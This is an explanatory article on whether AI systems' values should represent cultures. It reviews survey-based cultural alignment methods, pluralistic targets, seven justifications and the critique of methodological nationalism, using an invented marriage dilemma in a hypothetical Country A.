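# Should AI values represent cultures? The objections and the replies

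## What it means for an AI's values to represent a culture

Cultural representativeness is the goal that an AI system's expressed values match those of the cultural group it serves. Researchers pursue it mainly for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Research that measures and increases this match is called cultural alignment. Most of it goes country by country and uses each nation's survey answers as the target for a model to match.

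People outside the research field also want AI that represents cultures. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, Vukosi Marivate, who chairs data science at the University of Pretoria, says the widely used models are less relevant to people in many parts of the world and often give them useless or wrong results. Some countries have started building their own models. India's government launched the BharatGen project in September 2024, and its researchers drew a quarter of their training data from Indic languages, compared with about 0.01% in large mainstream models. Much of that effort concerns language and local knowledge, which are different from values.

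### Values and knowledge of values

Researchers use "a language model's values" to mean a pattern in what the model recommends, condemns, refuses or presents as normal. Social scientists make finer distinctions. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) separate values (broad aims, such as equality) from norms (expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting) and morals (judgements of right and wrong that carry praise and blame). They reviewed 281 papers on making models behave in socially desirable ways and found that authors often don't specify which of the three they mean, or whose.

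Take an invented case. In Country A, 70% of adults tell a survey that adult children should obey their parents about marriage. A woman of 24 who lives there asks an assistant whether she may marry against her parents' wishes. A model could contain the 70% figure and still tell her that the choice is hers, much as a foreign anthropologist might. It could also urge her to obey without any trace of the figure in its training. The figure is a fact about Country A, while the advice expresses a value. (Whether the law lets her marry without consent is also a factual matter, and the survey has no bearing on it.)

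Experiments show the gap between knowledge and advice. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in four ways. They translated the question and added nothing, told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They then measured how far each wording moved the model towards the answers people in that country had given, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 started about 0.34 away. Telling it the user's country reduced that distance by 0.007, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. Translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from people's answers.

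GPT-5.4 predicts a population's views better than it adopts them, and it hardly adopts them for a user who merely mentions her country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the three country prompts. Whether such a gap is a fault depends on what one wants from the model, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on that. But the gap makes a good prediction score weak evidence about the advice the woman in Country A would get.

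### The survey and the map

Nearly all of these studies draw on the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned people in almost 120 societies since 1981 about religion, family, work, politics, gender and other topics. In successive rounds called waves, it gives a standard questionnaire to a representative national sample in each society. Interviewers mostly meet people face to face in their homes, according to WVS Indonesia. The national samples are modest in size; the seventh-wave design for South Korea, for example, aimed for 1,200 adults. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, is planned to run through 2026.

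Hundreds of questions are an unwieldy target, so researchers usually compress them with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised this scatter plot, which has one point per country. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and its horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the vertical axis as how much weight religious doctrine has in a society, and the horizontal axis as how free individuals are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. The map also uses colour to group countries into named zones, including "Confucian", "African-Islamic", "English-speaking" and "Protestant Europe".

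*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators that determine a country's position: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, an index of "post-materialism" (roughly, whether people rank participation and free speech above order and stable prices) and an index of autonomy. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the two combinations of these answers along which respondents differ most. Each respondent gets a score on both, and the country's position is the average of those scores.

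None of the ten indicators is about marriage. The dilemma in Country A fits the WVS's description of the horizontal axis, since it concerns freedom from kin. The nearest indicator is the autonomy index, which weighs obedience and faith against independence as things children should learn. But that index counts towards the vertical axis, as the table of markers in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. A model could therefore match Country A's point exactly and still give the woman any answer.

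### The standard procedure

With the map in hand, the usual method has four steps.

1. Compute each country's point from its survey answers.
2. Put the same ten questions to the model, with the same answer options, and turn its replies into a point by the same arithmetic.
3. Measure the straight-line distance between the two points, d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). A smaller d counts as better alignment.
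4. Try to shrink d, either by changing the instructions the model receives or by training it further, and measure again.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure standard. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories, using the WVS and its European sister survey. The researchers first told each model to answer as "an average human being", without naming a country, and repeated the questions in up to ten slightly different wordings. The answers placed all five models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with GPT-4o at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

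The researchers then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group would. The instruction for Thailand began "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of the countries. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model's answers had been close to Finland's until it was told to answer as a Finn, which suggests that the prompt made it rely on an exaggerated picture of the country.

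In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found the same Western default and the same benefit from naming a country. They also used a program to search for the wording that made d smallest. On countries not used in the search, the best such prompt for Meta's Llama 4 gave an average distance of 0.82, compared with 2.01 for a handwritten prompt. For Llama 3.3, the handwritten prompt did better.

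More recent models do well when they only have to locate a country on the map. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. The researchers computed the map differently, so their distances are on a smaller scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. With no country named, the models missed by 0.49 to 0.62. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24, a cut of roughly two thirds, compared with about one third for GPT-4o in the older test. Errors still ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The results show that current models can predict fairly accurately where countries stand, because the researchers asked each model how a population's answers would divide among the options. They did not test what the models would say to a person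 who lives in one of those countries.

Training is the costlier way to shrink the distance. Developers can train a model from scratch on a culture's own texts, as projects in Sweden and Japan have tried, or fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fine-tuning. Cultural prompting costs almost nothing by comparison, which explains much of its popularity, but it can fail badly. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a different questionnaire, the one behind the psychologist Geert Hofstede's "cultural dimensions". When prompted to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France.

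A small d is uncertain evidence that a model represents a culture. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's replies to a questionnaire predict its behaviour in ordinary conversation. Nguyen and Ahmad also found, in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), that changing only the prompt's tone can move a model by up to 2.4 map units. To get closer to real use, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* replaces the survey questions with scenarios and converts the model's choices back to the survey's scales.

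### Average, distribution and range

The procedure above also determines what it means to match a group whose members disagree, though this choice is usually not discussed. A model could match at least three targets. An average target is the group's typical answer. A distribution target is the share of the group that gives each answer. A range target is the set of views held within the group, regardless of how many people hold each one.

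Tao and colleagues asked models to answer as an "average human being" and compared the replies with a country's mean. A mean doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. If everyone in one country answers 5 on a ten-point scale, and people in another are split evenly between 1 and 9, both countries average 5.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) drew similar distinctions when it defined three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to serve people with diverse values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the chosen population does, which makes it the formal version of a distribution target. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A range target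 is similar but narrower, because it covers only the views held in one group. A steerably pluralistic model can take on a given perspective when asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment as a popular use of steering. Steering a model towards Country A doesn't settle which views it should match, since the country is split 70% to 30%.

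If the assistant's target is the culture's average values, it gives the 24-year-old woman the majority's answer, that she should follow her parents' wishes. It presents obedience as normal and need not mention that three in ten of her compatriots disagree.

If a model must strictly match the distribution of opinion in a culture, about seven of every ten women who ask hear that they should obey, three hear that they may choose, and chance decides who hears which. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents in a simulation, but it is hard to defend as advice to one person. A developer could have the assistant state the split instead ("about seven in ten people here would say you should obey"), but then it reports a fact and recommends nothing. Sorensen and colleagues, who want researchers to compare distributions rather than averages, concede another drawback: if a harmful opinion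 is common, the model will voice it often.

Under a range target, the assistant describes the views that people in Country A hold. It explains why many families expect obedience and why a sizeable minority thinks an adult should decide for herself. Perhaps others would have her wait, or ask an uncle to mediate. The assistant leaves the decision to her. This is the hardest kind of answer to produce, and developers have begun to train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses human feedback to teach a single small model to cover several perspectives. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable or common enough to include, and a poor choice makes fringe opinions look more accepted than they are.

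A change in opinion would also affect the AI's advice differently under each target. Suppose support for obedience in Country A fell from 70% to 49%. An AI with the average target would reverse its advice, one with the distribution target would change its advice to about one woman in five, and one with the range target would not change its advice.

### The objections in brief

Critics raise four objections to making an AI's values represent a culture. The first is that it relies on essentialism, treating a culture as a bounded thing with fixed content that all its members share. The second is that it ignores dissent, so people who reject the prevailing view, perhaps including the person asking the AI, are left out of the account of what their own country values. The third is that it gives authority to local elites, because someone has to declare what the culture holds and the powerful are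 best placed to do so. The fourth is that it mistakes representation for correctness, since a belief isn't right just because 70% of people hold it.

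## Deciding what representation is supposed to achieve

A developer who is told to make the assistant in Country A representative should ask why, because the reason determines which group counts, what the assistant should match and how to tell whether it has succeeded. People who call for cultural representativeness give at least seven reasons, not counting relativism, the view that right and wrong themselves depend on the culture. Few of the seven support matching a national average, and what the assistant tells the 24-year-old woman about her marriage depends on which reason the developer adopts.

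### Usefulness and fair treatment

The most practical reason is that an assistant helps people more when it understands their circumstances, including the customs, values and expectations of those around them. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) make this case with invented examples in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, a label for the narrow populations that psychologists usually study.) In one example, an 11-year-old Romanian asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In another, a developer tests a teaching tool with measures of individual achievement, then takes it to Indian villages, where it fails with pupils who value working together. The Indian example itself relies on a stereotype, since it treats the whole country as "collectivist".

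To be useful to the woman in Country A, the assistant needs to know how her parents are likely to react, what the law says and what other women in her position have done. It must know about the 70% who favour obedience, but it needn't agree with them. Another woman with the same question may need different help if she has a job in a distant city and little fear of a family quarrel. Usefulness is therefore a reason to match the user rather than the national average, which is at most a first guess about someone the assistant knows nothing about.

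Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, reach a similar view from a different starting point. They want AI to actively support human flourishing but argue that users and communities should decide what flourishing means, because a system that pushes its own idea of a good life is paternalistic. They don't say whose view should prevail when a user and her community disagree, as they do in Country A.

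Models also misjudge what local people find important. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions from residents of nine countries of what matters most in their culture, sorted them into 11 categories, and compared them with descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 45% of the residents' mentions concerned architecture and physical places, and only about 7% concerned values, norms, beliefs or morality. The models covered all the categories fairly evenly. GPT-4o and Claude also matched residents less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend.

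The three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, which the researchers attribute to a bias in the training data that all three share. But some of that correlation comes from how the errors are calculated. Subtracting the same lopsided human profile from three fairly even model profiles leaves similar remainders.

Fair treatment is a different reason because it depends on comparing groups. A company that offers a product to everyone owes them all comparable quality. Its models serve some groups much worse than others, so it owes the worse-served groups an improvement. Mihalcea and colleagues call for "even performance across groups", and imagine a Canadian school whose software misreads pupils who write in a local French dialect but works well for English speakers. They trace part of the problem to the people who label training data. On Mechanical Turk, a popular site for such work, 75%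 of annotators came from the United States and 16% from India.

In Country A, a developer concerned with fairness would check whether women who write in a minority language get answers as accurate and thorough as everyone else's. A national average could hide a gap, since good service in the capital can outweigh bad service in the provinces. Fairness supports matching a group's values only if advice that conflicts with the group's opinions serves its members worse, and such advice may serve the 30% who reject obedience better.

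### Consent and fair principles

According to the argument from legitimacy, an assistant that advises millions of people has a form of power because it influences how they live. People should have a say in anything with that kind of influence over them, so the people of Country A should have a say in the assistant's values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws a parallel with democracy and proposes that an AI's principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them.

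The World Values Survey isn't such a process. Its respondents give opinions about their own lives and societies. They don't hear opposing arguments, vote on how an AI assistant should advise strangers, or have a chance to reverse the result. Someone can believe that children should obey their parents and still object to software that tells other people's daughters to do so. If a citizens' assembly in Country A decided, after a fair debate, that the assistant should stay neutral in family disputes, that decision would have a better claim to legitimacy than a policy based on the 70% figure.

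Asking people directly about AI comes a little closer. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people online in 13 countries. Respondents chose the three identities most important to their culture from a list of 19. Overall, 48% chose religion or tradition, 39% family, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% nationality. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues took their residents' descriptions from this survey.

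The survey also asked whether any aspects of people's culture should never appear in generative AI tools. Between 23% (in Mexico) and 43% (in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part) said yes, and many of them named sacred objects, texts or rituals. These answers concern how AI depicts a culture. The researchers didn't ask whether an assistant should hold or recommend local values, so the results can't show whether people in Country A would want it to side with the majority. The results do give developers a reason to doubt that the nation is the group people care about most, and van Liemt and colleagues warn that national totals can erase minorities.

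Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, goes further and argues that developers should search for fair principles rather than for matching values. The argument starts from the gap between facts and values. What people do or believe can't settle what an AI ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Gabriel also objects to building in a single moral theory. Every leading candidate has implausible implications or leaves too much open. Even a correct theory wouldn't persuade everyone, since reasonable people disagree about how to live, so building it in would impose it on those who reject it. Gabriel concludes that developers need principles people can accept despite their different moralities, and describes three ways to find them.

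One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. In Country A, such principles might stop the assistant from helping anyone force the woman into a marriage, without settling how it should discuss her parents' disappointment.

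Another is the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the daughter or a parent would have reason to protect each person's control over her own life. Gabriel tentatively expects people behind the veil to value human control over AI for a similar reason.

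The remaining route is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. It comes closest to using survey answers as a target, but Gabriel sees serious obstacles to it.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling apply the idea of fair principles to two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals give too little guidance when an AI deals with several parties, and that the usual justifications for them are of the wrong kind. They instead understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. The woman in Country A has a claim to run her own life. Her parents may have claims too, perhaps to honesty or to a hearing, even though they aren't using the assistant. A 70% majority doesn't show how to weigh these claims.

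General principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case, as Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. In much of the data where people compare AI answers, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. A fair process could produce both "respect her choice" and "respect family ties", but the assistant would still have to judge which matters more in a given case, and cultural assumptions can re-enter through that judgement.

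### Moral diversity and minority cultures

Some people want AI values to represent many cultures because they fear that AI will make the world's moral views more alike. They argue that moral diversity is valuable, that a few models now advise a large part of humanity, and that models with one outlook will gradually spread it. Mihalcea and colleagues, for example, argue that humans owe their success to learning from one another across cultures, and that large models act like a single "super-human" that erases some of that knowledge.

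In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether a model makes countries look more alike than they are. They took 13 questions that appear in both the WVS and its European sister survey. In each, respondents rate how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Without naming a country, the researchers put every question to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini ten times in each language the survey interviewers had used. Where a country had several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. For Nigeria, the weights were 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

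For each pair among some 90 countries and territories, they then calculated the distance between the two sets of answers:

d(a, b) = √(average over the questions of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' average answers to question i. The result is the distance between the countries in the survey data minus the distance between them in the model's answers. If two countries differ by 4 points on every question in the survey but by 1 point in the model's answers, the result is 3, meaning the model has brought them closer together.

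The model mainly compressed differences between WEIRD countries and the rest. Distances within each of those groups stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. The pattern also depended on the topic:

- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered near those typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. These questions produced most of the compression. (Vicario and colleagues at one point call the model stricter than non-WEIRD populations here, but their own discussion implies that it was more accepting.)
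- On bribery, tax cheating, fare-dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned almost everything in every language, more harshly than most populations do.
- On suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, it tended to be more accepting than people outside the WEIRD group, but the groups overlapped a good deal.
- On political violence, people nearly everywhere gave low scores, while the model's answers varied more from country to country than theirs did.

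The method accounts for some of the compression. Interviewers used Spanish for all of the interviews in Mexico and 95% of those in Spain, so the two countries get nearly identical model scores however the model behaves. The study also covers only one small, older model. Because it measures the model's answers, it can't show that people's views are converging.

None of the 13 questions concerns obedience to parents, but that topic resembles the personal ones, on which compression was strongest. If the model compresses answers on it too, the woman in Country A would get much the same advice as a woman in Sweden. Training the assistant on Country A's average would restore the difference between the countries, but it would also leave out the views of the 30% who disagree. Someone who values moral diversity should therefore prefer a range target. They also need to explain which differences are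 worth keeping, because if variety were all that mattered, the model's scattered answers on political violence would count as a success.

Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, offer a related argument about minority cultures. They start from the philosopher Will Kymlicka's observation that a state can't avoid promoting some cultural identities over others, because it has to use some language and some customs. Many legal systems compensate by giving minorities room for their own schools, languages and religious practices. A minority school can choose its own books, but it can't train its own large model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minority languages have. When the school uses someone else's model, it imports the majority's assumptions. Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law should regulate how companies train models as well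 as what the models produce.

They overstate how little a minority can do, since a community can adapt an open-weight model for far less than it costs to train one. But their argument clearly counts against using national averages. Suppose most of the 30% in Country A belong to a minority people whose young adults choose their own partners. If the woman belongs to that people, an assistant that follows the national majority puts her culture under the very pressure that minority rights exist to limit. Protecting her culture would mean letting its members shape the assistant they use.

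### National self-determination

Of the justifications considered here, only a nation's right to govern itself directly identifies the nation as the group to represent. A people is entitled to live under principles it has endorsed, and AI systems increasingly apply principles when they advise people or make decisions about them. So an AI in Country A should apply Country A's principles rather than those of a foreign company. Gabriel finds this appealing if the principles have the right kind of support, and notes that Rawls's tradition extends the idea to non-liberal societies. Americans already do something similar when they criticise parole algorithms for violating their own justice system's idea of fairness.

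Even this argument doesn't support matching average opinion. A nation expresses its public principles through its constitution, laws and institutions, and these can differ from what most people think privately. If Country A's law lets adults marry without their parents' consent, national self-determination gives the assistant a reason to tell the woman she has this right, even though 70% of adults would rather she obeyed them.

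Gabriel also gives three reasons why national principles are not enough. First, some widely supported practices are oppressive, and governing a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, which is relevant to governments that want to set a model's values. Second, countries with decent but different principles can still come into conflict. Third, AI may be hard to divide along borders, much as the internet kept many of its original design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it.

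### Living together without agreement

Many plans for safe AI assume that rational agents would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They reject the axiom partly because some disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They also argue that people learn many of their culture's rules without knowing what the rules are for, and so can't easily tell the essential ones from the arbitrary ones.

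Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People will keep disagreeing about values, even under good conditions for discussion.
2. Societies stay together anyway, because conventions, norms and institutions help people to manage their conflicts.
3. AI that applies one set of values everywhere will provoke resistance and weaken trust in those institutions.
4. Developers should therefore aim for behaviour that is appropriate to each setting, rather than for agreement on values.

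In this proposal, "appropriateness" means conduct that fits the norms of a particular context. A mildly offensive joke might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one for technical support. The proposal has four design principles: give AI systems rich information about the context, let communities customise them, keep updating them from feedback, and spread authority over them among users, developers, platforms and regulators. The developer of the underlying model would still set basic safety limits.

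The communities in the proposal include religious groups and trade unions, so it gives no special status to the national average. In Country A, a religious congregation's assistant might explain the duty to obey, while a university counselling service's assistant might help the woman plan a difficult conversation. A general-purpose assistant that serves both communities would have to find an answer that both could accept.

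Leibo and colleagues also challenge the search for fair principles. They borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed values of a particular community, and "thin" morality, which is supposed to hold everywhere. They argue that attempts to write thin principles always bring in assumptions from someone's thick morality. Many parents in Country A would think "Let adults choose for themselves" favors their daughter, though it may sound neutral to a software developer. Gabriel could reply that a fair principle needn't please everyone, as long as people with different values have reason to accept it. But he concedes that it may be too early to speak of a worldwide consensus on AI.

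The conflict argument relies on a prediction that uniform AI will cause unrest. Peace can also disadvantage whoever has less power, and Leibo and colleagues list coercion and inertia among the things that keep societies stable. In Country A, families might quarrel least if daughters always gave in. The preference for peaceful coexistence isn't neutral either because, as Leibo and colleagues note, many cultures put sacred values above survival. They say their approach isn't relativist, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions help people live together. But such research can't establish how much unfairness is acceptable for the sake of peace.

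The seven justifications, and fair principles as their rival, lead to different choices:

| Justification | Group | Target | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The individual user | Her situation and aims | The answer helps her |
| Fair treatment | Groups that models serve badly | Equal quality of service | Gaps in quality between groups shrink |
| Legitimacy | Everyone the assistant influences | Rules from a fair procedure | People had a real say and can revise the result |
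| Moral diversity | People with differing views, within and between countries | Range of views | Minority views remain visible |
| Protecting minority cultures | Each minority community | The community's own norms | Its members can shape the AI they use |
| National self-determination | Citizens of a state | Public principles they endorse | The AI follows those principles, within limits |
| Avoiding conflict | Communities that must live together | Norms of each setting | Fewer destructive conflicts, without silencing the weak |
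| Fair principles (the rival) | Everyone with a claim at stake | Principles acceptable across moralities | People with different values endorse them on reflection |

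## Choosing the group: nations, civilizations, languages or religions

Researchers in cultural alignment seldom explain why they group people by country, although only the argument from national self-determination singles out the nation. Social scientists call this habit methodological nationalism, which means taking the nation-state for granted as the natural unit of social study.

### Methodological nationalism

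Wimmer and Glick Schiller (2002), in *Methodological nationalism and beyond*, traced the habit through sociology, economics, history and anthropology, with a focus on migration. A shorter version of the argument, *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration* (2003), describes a "container model" of society, in which one culture, one political system, one economy and one group of people all share the same border. Immigrants don't fit the model, so scholars who relied on it saw them as an anomaly.

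Wimmer and Glick Schiller distinguish three forms of the habit, which they call ignoring, naturalization and territorial limitation. Cultural alignment research has examples of each.

Ignoring nationalism means leaving it out of the explanation. Max Weber and Émile Durkheim expected national feeling to fade as societies modernised, though they lived through an age of nationalist wars. Researchers leave a similar gap when they explain a model's values only by its developer's nationality. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) cites studies in which Chinese models scored higher on collectivism and American ones on individualism, as well as newer evidence that Chinese models may be closer to American values. Researchers can't tell from such scores whether a model absorbed a culture or its developer obeyed a state. Gardels reports in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that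 China's internet regulator requires generated content to "embody core socialist values". Some researchers do examine nationalism itself. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of commercial models, cites Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities*, a classic history of how people came to think of themselves as nations.

Naturalization means accepting the nation as the unit of study without asking whether it is the right one. Luther and Brown set out to test how well models adapt to "other cultures", and the cultures they list are all states: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. *Methodological nationalism* (2010), a blog essay on Wimmer and Glick Schiller's work, describes the Alsatians, Bretons and Basques within France alone as communities with distinct identities and histories.

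Territorial limitation means ending the analysis at the border. One of Wimmer and Glick Schiller's examples is a history of French citizenship that leaves out the French colonies. Tao and colleagues' cultural prompt has the same limit, since it describes someone born in a country and still living there. For Thailand, that leaves out both a Thai cook in London and a Burmese-born builder who has spent twenty years in Bangkok.

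Wimmer and Glick Schiller don't conclude that nations are unreal, and they warn against the opposite mistake, "fluidism", in which scholars see only movement and mixture. In a passage that *Methodological nationalism* quotes, they say they can't yet offer tools free of the assumption.

### Why researchers use countries anyway

Researchers choose nations largely because national data are convenient to use. By 2011 the World Values Survey had national samples from 97 countries, which held almost 90% of the world's population (Inglehart and Welzel 2011). Nobody keeps a register of all Kurdish speakers or all Pentecostals from which to draw a comparable sample. Wimmer and Glick Schiller point out that government departments produce almost all statistics, so national populations have already been counted.

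Laws also apply by country. An assistant in Country A has to get the country's marriage law right, and its developer answers to the regulators there. Companies launch, license and price their products by country. These are good reasons to have a version of the assistant for Country A, but they don't show that the country's 70% majority speaks for everyone who will use that version.

A better defence is that states make their inhabitants more alike. Children learn the same lessons in the same official language, and adults follow the same elections. If nationalism is as powerful as Wimmer and Glick Schiller believe, it should have had some effect on what people value. Researchers can measure how large the differences between countries are compared with those within them.

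### How tests of culture define their subject

The choice of group also affects how researchers test models. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 culture-related benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They picked the benchmarks by hand for close reading, so their counts don't estimate how common a fault is across the field.

They first sorted the benchmarks by what each takes culture to be:

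- Culture as knowledge consists of facts, such as foods and holidays. A test of this kind might ask what families in Country A exchange at an engagement.
- Culture as preference consists of shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys. The test would be whether the model agrees with the 70%.
- Culture as dynamics (or performance) is what people do in a particular situation. Can the model help a daughter word a refusal that her father will listen to?
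- Culture as bias concerns stereotypes. A test might check whether the model assumes that every woman in Country A is a victim.

Most prominent benchmarks test knowledge or preference. AlKhamissi and colleagues identified six recurring faults and marked which benchmarks had each one. Their table has 21 entries, although they say they reviewed 20 benchmarks.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Entries marked, of 21 |
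|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Reddit, X and Wikipedia supply the material, and their users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Countries treated as cultures | Ethnic, linguistic and religious differences inside a country disappear | 6 |
| Annotators treated as representatives | A few people who label data stand in for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Rating scales and yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
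| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions omit the history and circumstances behind a norm | 4 |

Six benchmarks were marked for treating countries as cultures, but that is probably an undercount. NormAd, which was not marked, tests how models judge etiquette in 75 countries. Units other than countries can be worse, as two of the six show. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture".

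As their main remedy, AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that social scientists help lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the model. They would keep the nation as "one layer among many", alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. Test designers would compare how people use an idea such as kinship or authority in law, religion, activism and daily life. In Country A, they would ask what judges, clergy, women's groups and parents each mean by obedience. Annotators could explain themselves and disagree, and communities would help write the scenarios and say which disputes matter. Benchmarks would record those disputes and combine all four ideas of culture.

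AlKhamissi and colleagues haven't tested whether models built or judged this way serve anyone better. They want anthropologists to help remove the assumption that cultures are unified and rooted in one territory, but Wimmer and Glick Schiller found that anthropologists had often made that assumption about the cultures they studied.

### Civilizational blocs

Some people would have AI represent groups larger than nations. Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, expects each "great cultural space" to align its AI with its own sensitivities. He contrasts a "Judeo-Christian West" of sovereign individuals with a China whose traditions stress interdependence. Gardels admits the risk of "reductive essentialism", and quotes the French AI entrepreneur Arthur Mensch as saying French and American values differ too.

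Most talk of civilizational blocs, meaning groups of countries classed together as one civilization, draws partly on the work of the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Huntington (1993) defined a civilization as the broadest cultural identity people have short of being human. He listed seven or eight: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and "possibly African". He predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would occur between them. He also claimed that views of the relations between parents and children differ between civilizations, which would make the bloc relevant to the woman in Country A.

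Huntington was less rigid than his reputation suggests. He accepted that civilizations overlap and that people can redefine their identities. But a few pages later he wrote that, in a conflict between civilizations, what you are is a given that can't be changed. His scheme depends on the second claim, because civilizations can't be fixed blocs if people can move between them.

Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000) tested the prediction about conflict in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, using military disputes between states from 1950 to 1992. After controlling for shared borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and economic ties, they found that pairs of states from different civilizations were no more likely to get into disputes than pairs from the same one. Disputes were significantly rarer only between Western states, and disputes between civilizations became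 less common as the Cold War waned.

Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied that well over 90% of those years fell during the Cold War, while his thesis was about the period after it. This was a fair complaint about most of the data. Chiozza (2002), in *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, then extended the period to 1997 and found no support for the thesis in the first eight years after the Cold War either.

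These results are evidence against using blocs to predict war, but much weaker evidence against using them to describe values, since countries can agree about marriage and still fight over a river. For values, the closest thing to a bloc is a zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The World Values Survey reports that countries and zones have kept "astoundingly stable" positions relative to each other since the early 1980s. That stability suggests that the map records something real, but countries in the same zone can still differ. Big Think notes that Morocco and Yemen lie closer to Armenia, in the Orthodox zone, than to Qatar, which shares their "African-Islamic" zone. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* (World Values Survey, 2020) also places Zambia and Rwanda, where most people are Christian, in the African-Islamic zone.

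In MultiLingual's *Inglehart-Welzel*, a Belgian writer objects to the map's zone names because they mix religion, language and geography. The writer also doubts that even Belgium, with its Dutch-speaking Flemings and French-speaking Walloons, belongs on the map as a single point.

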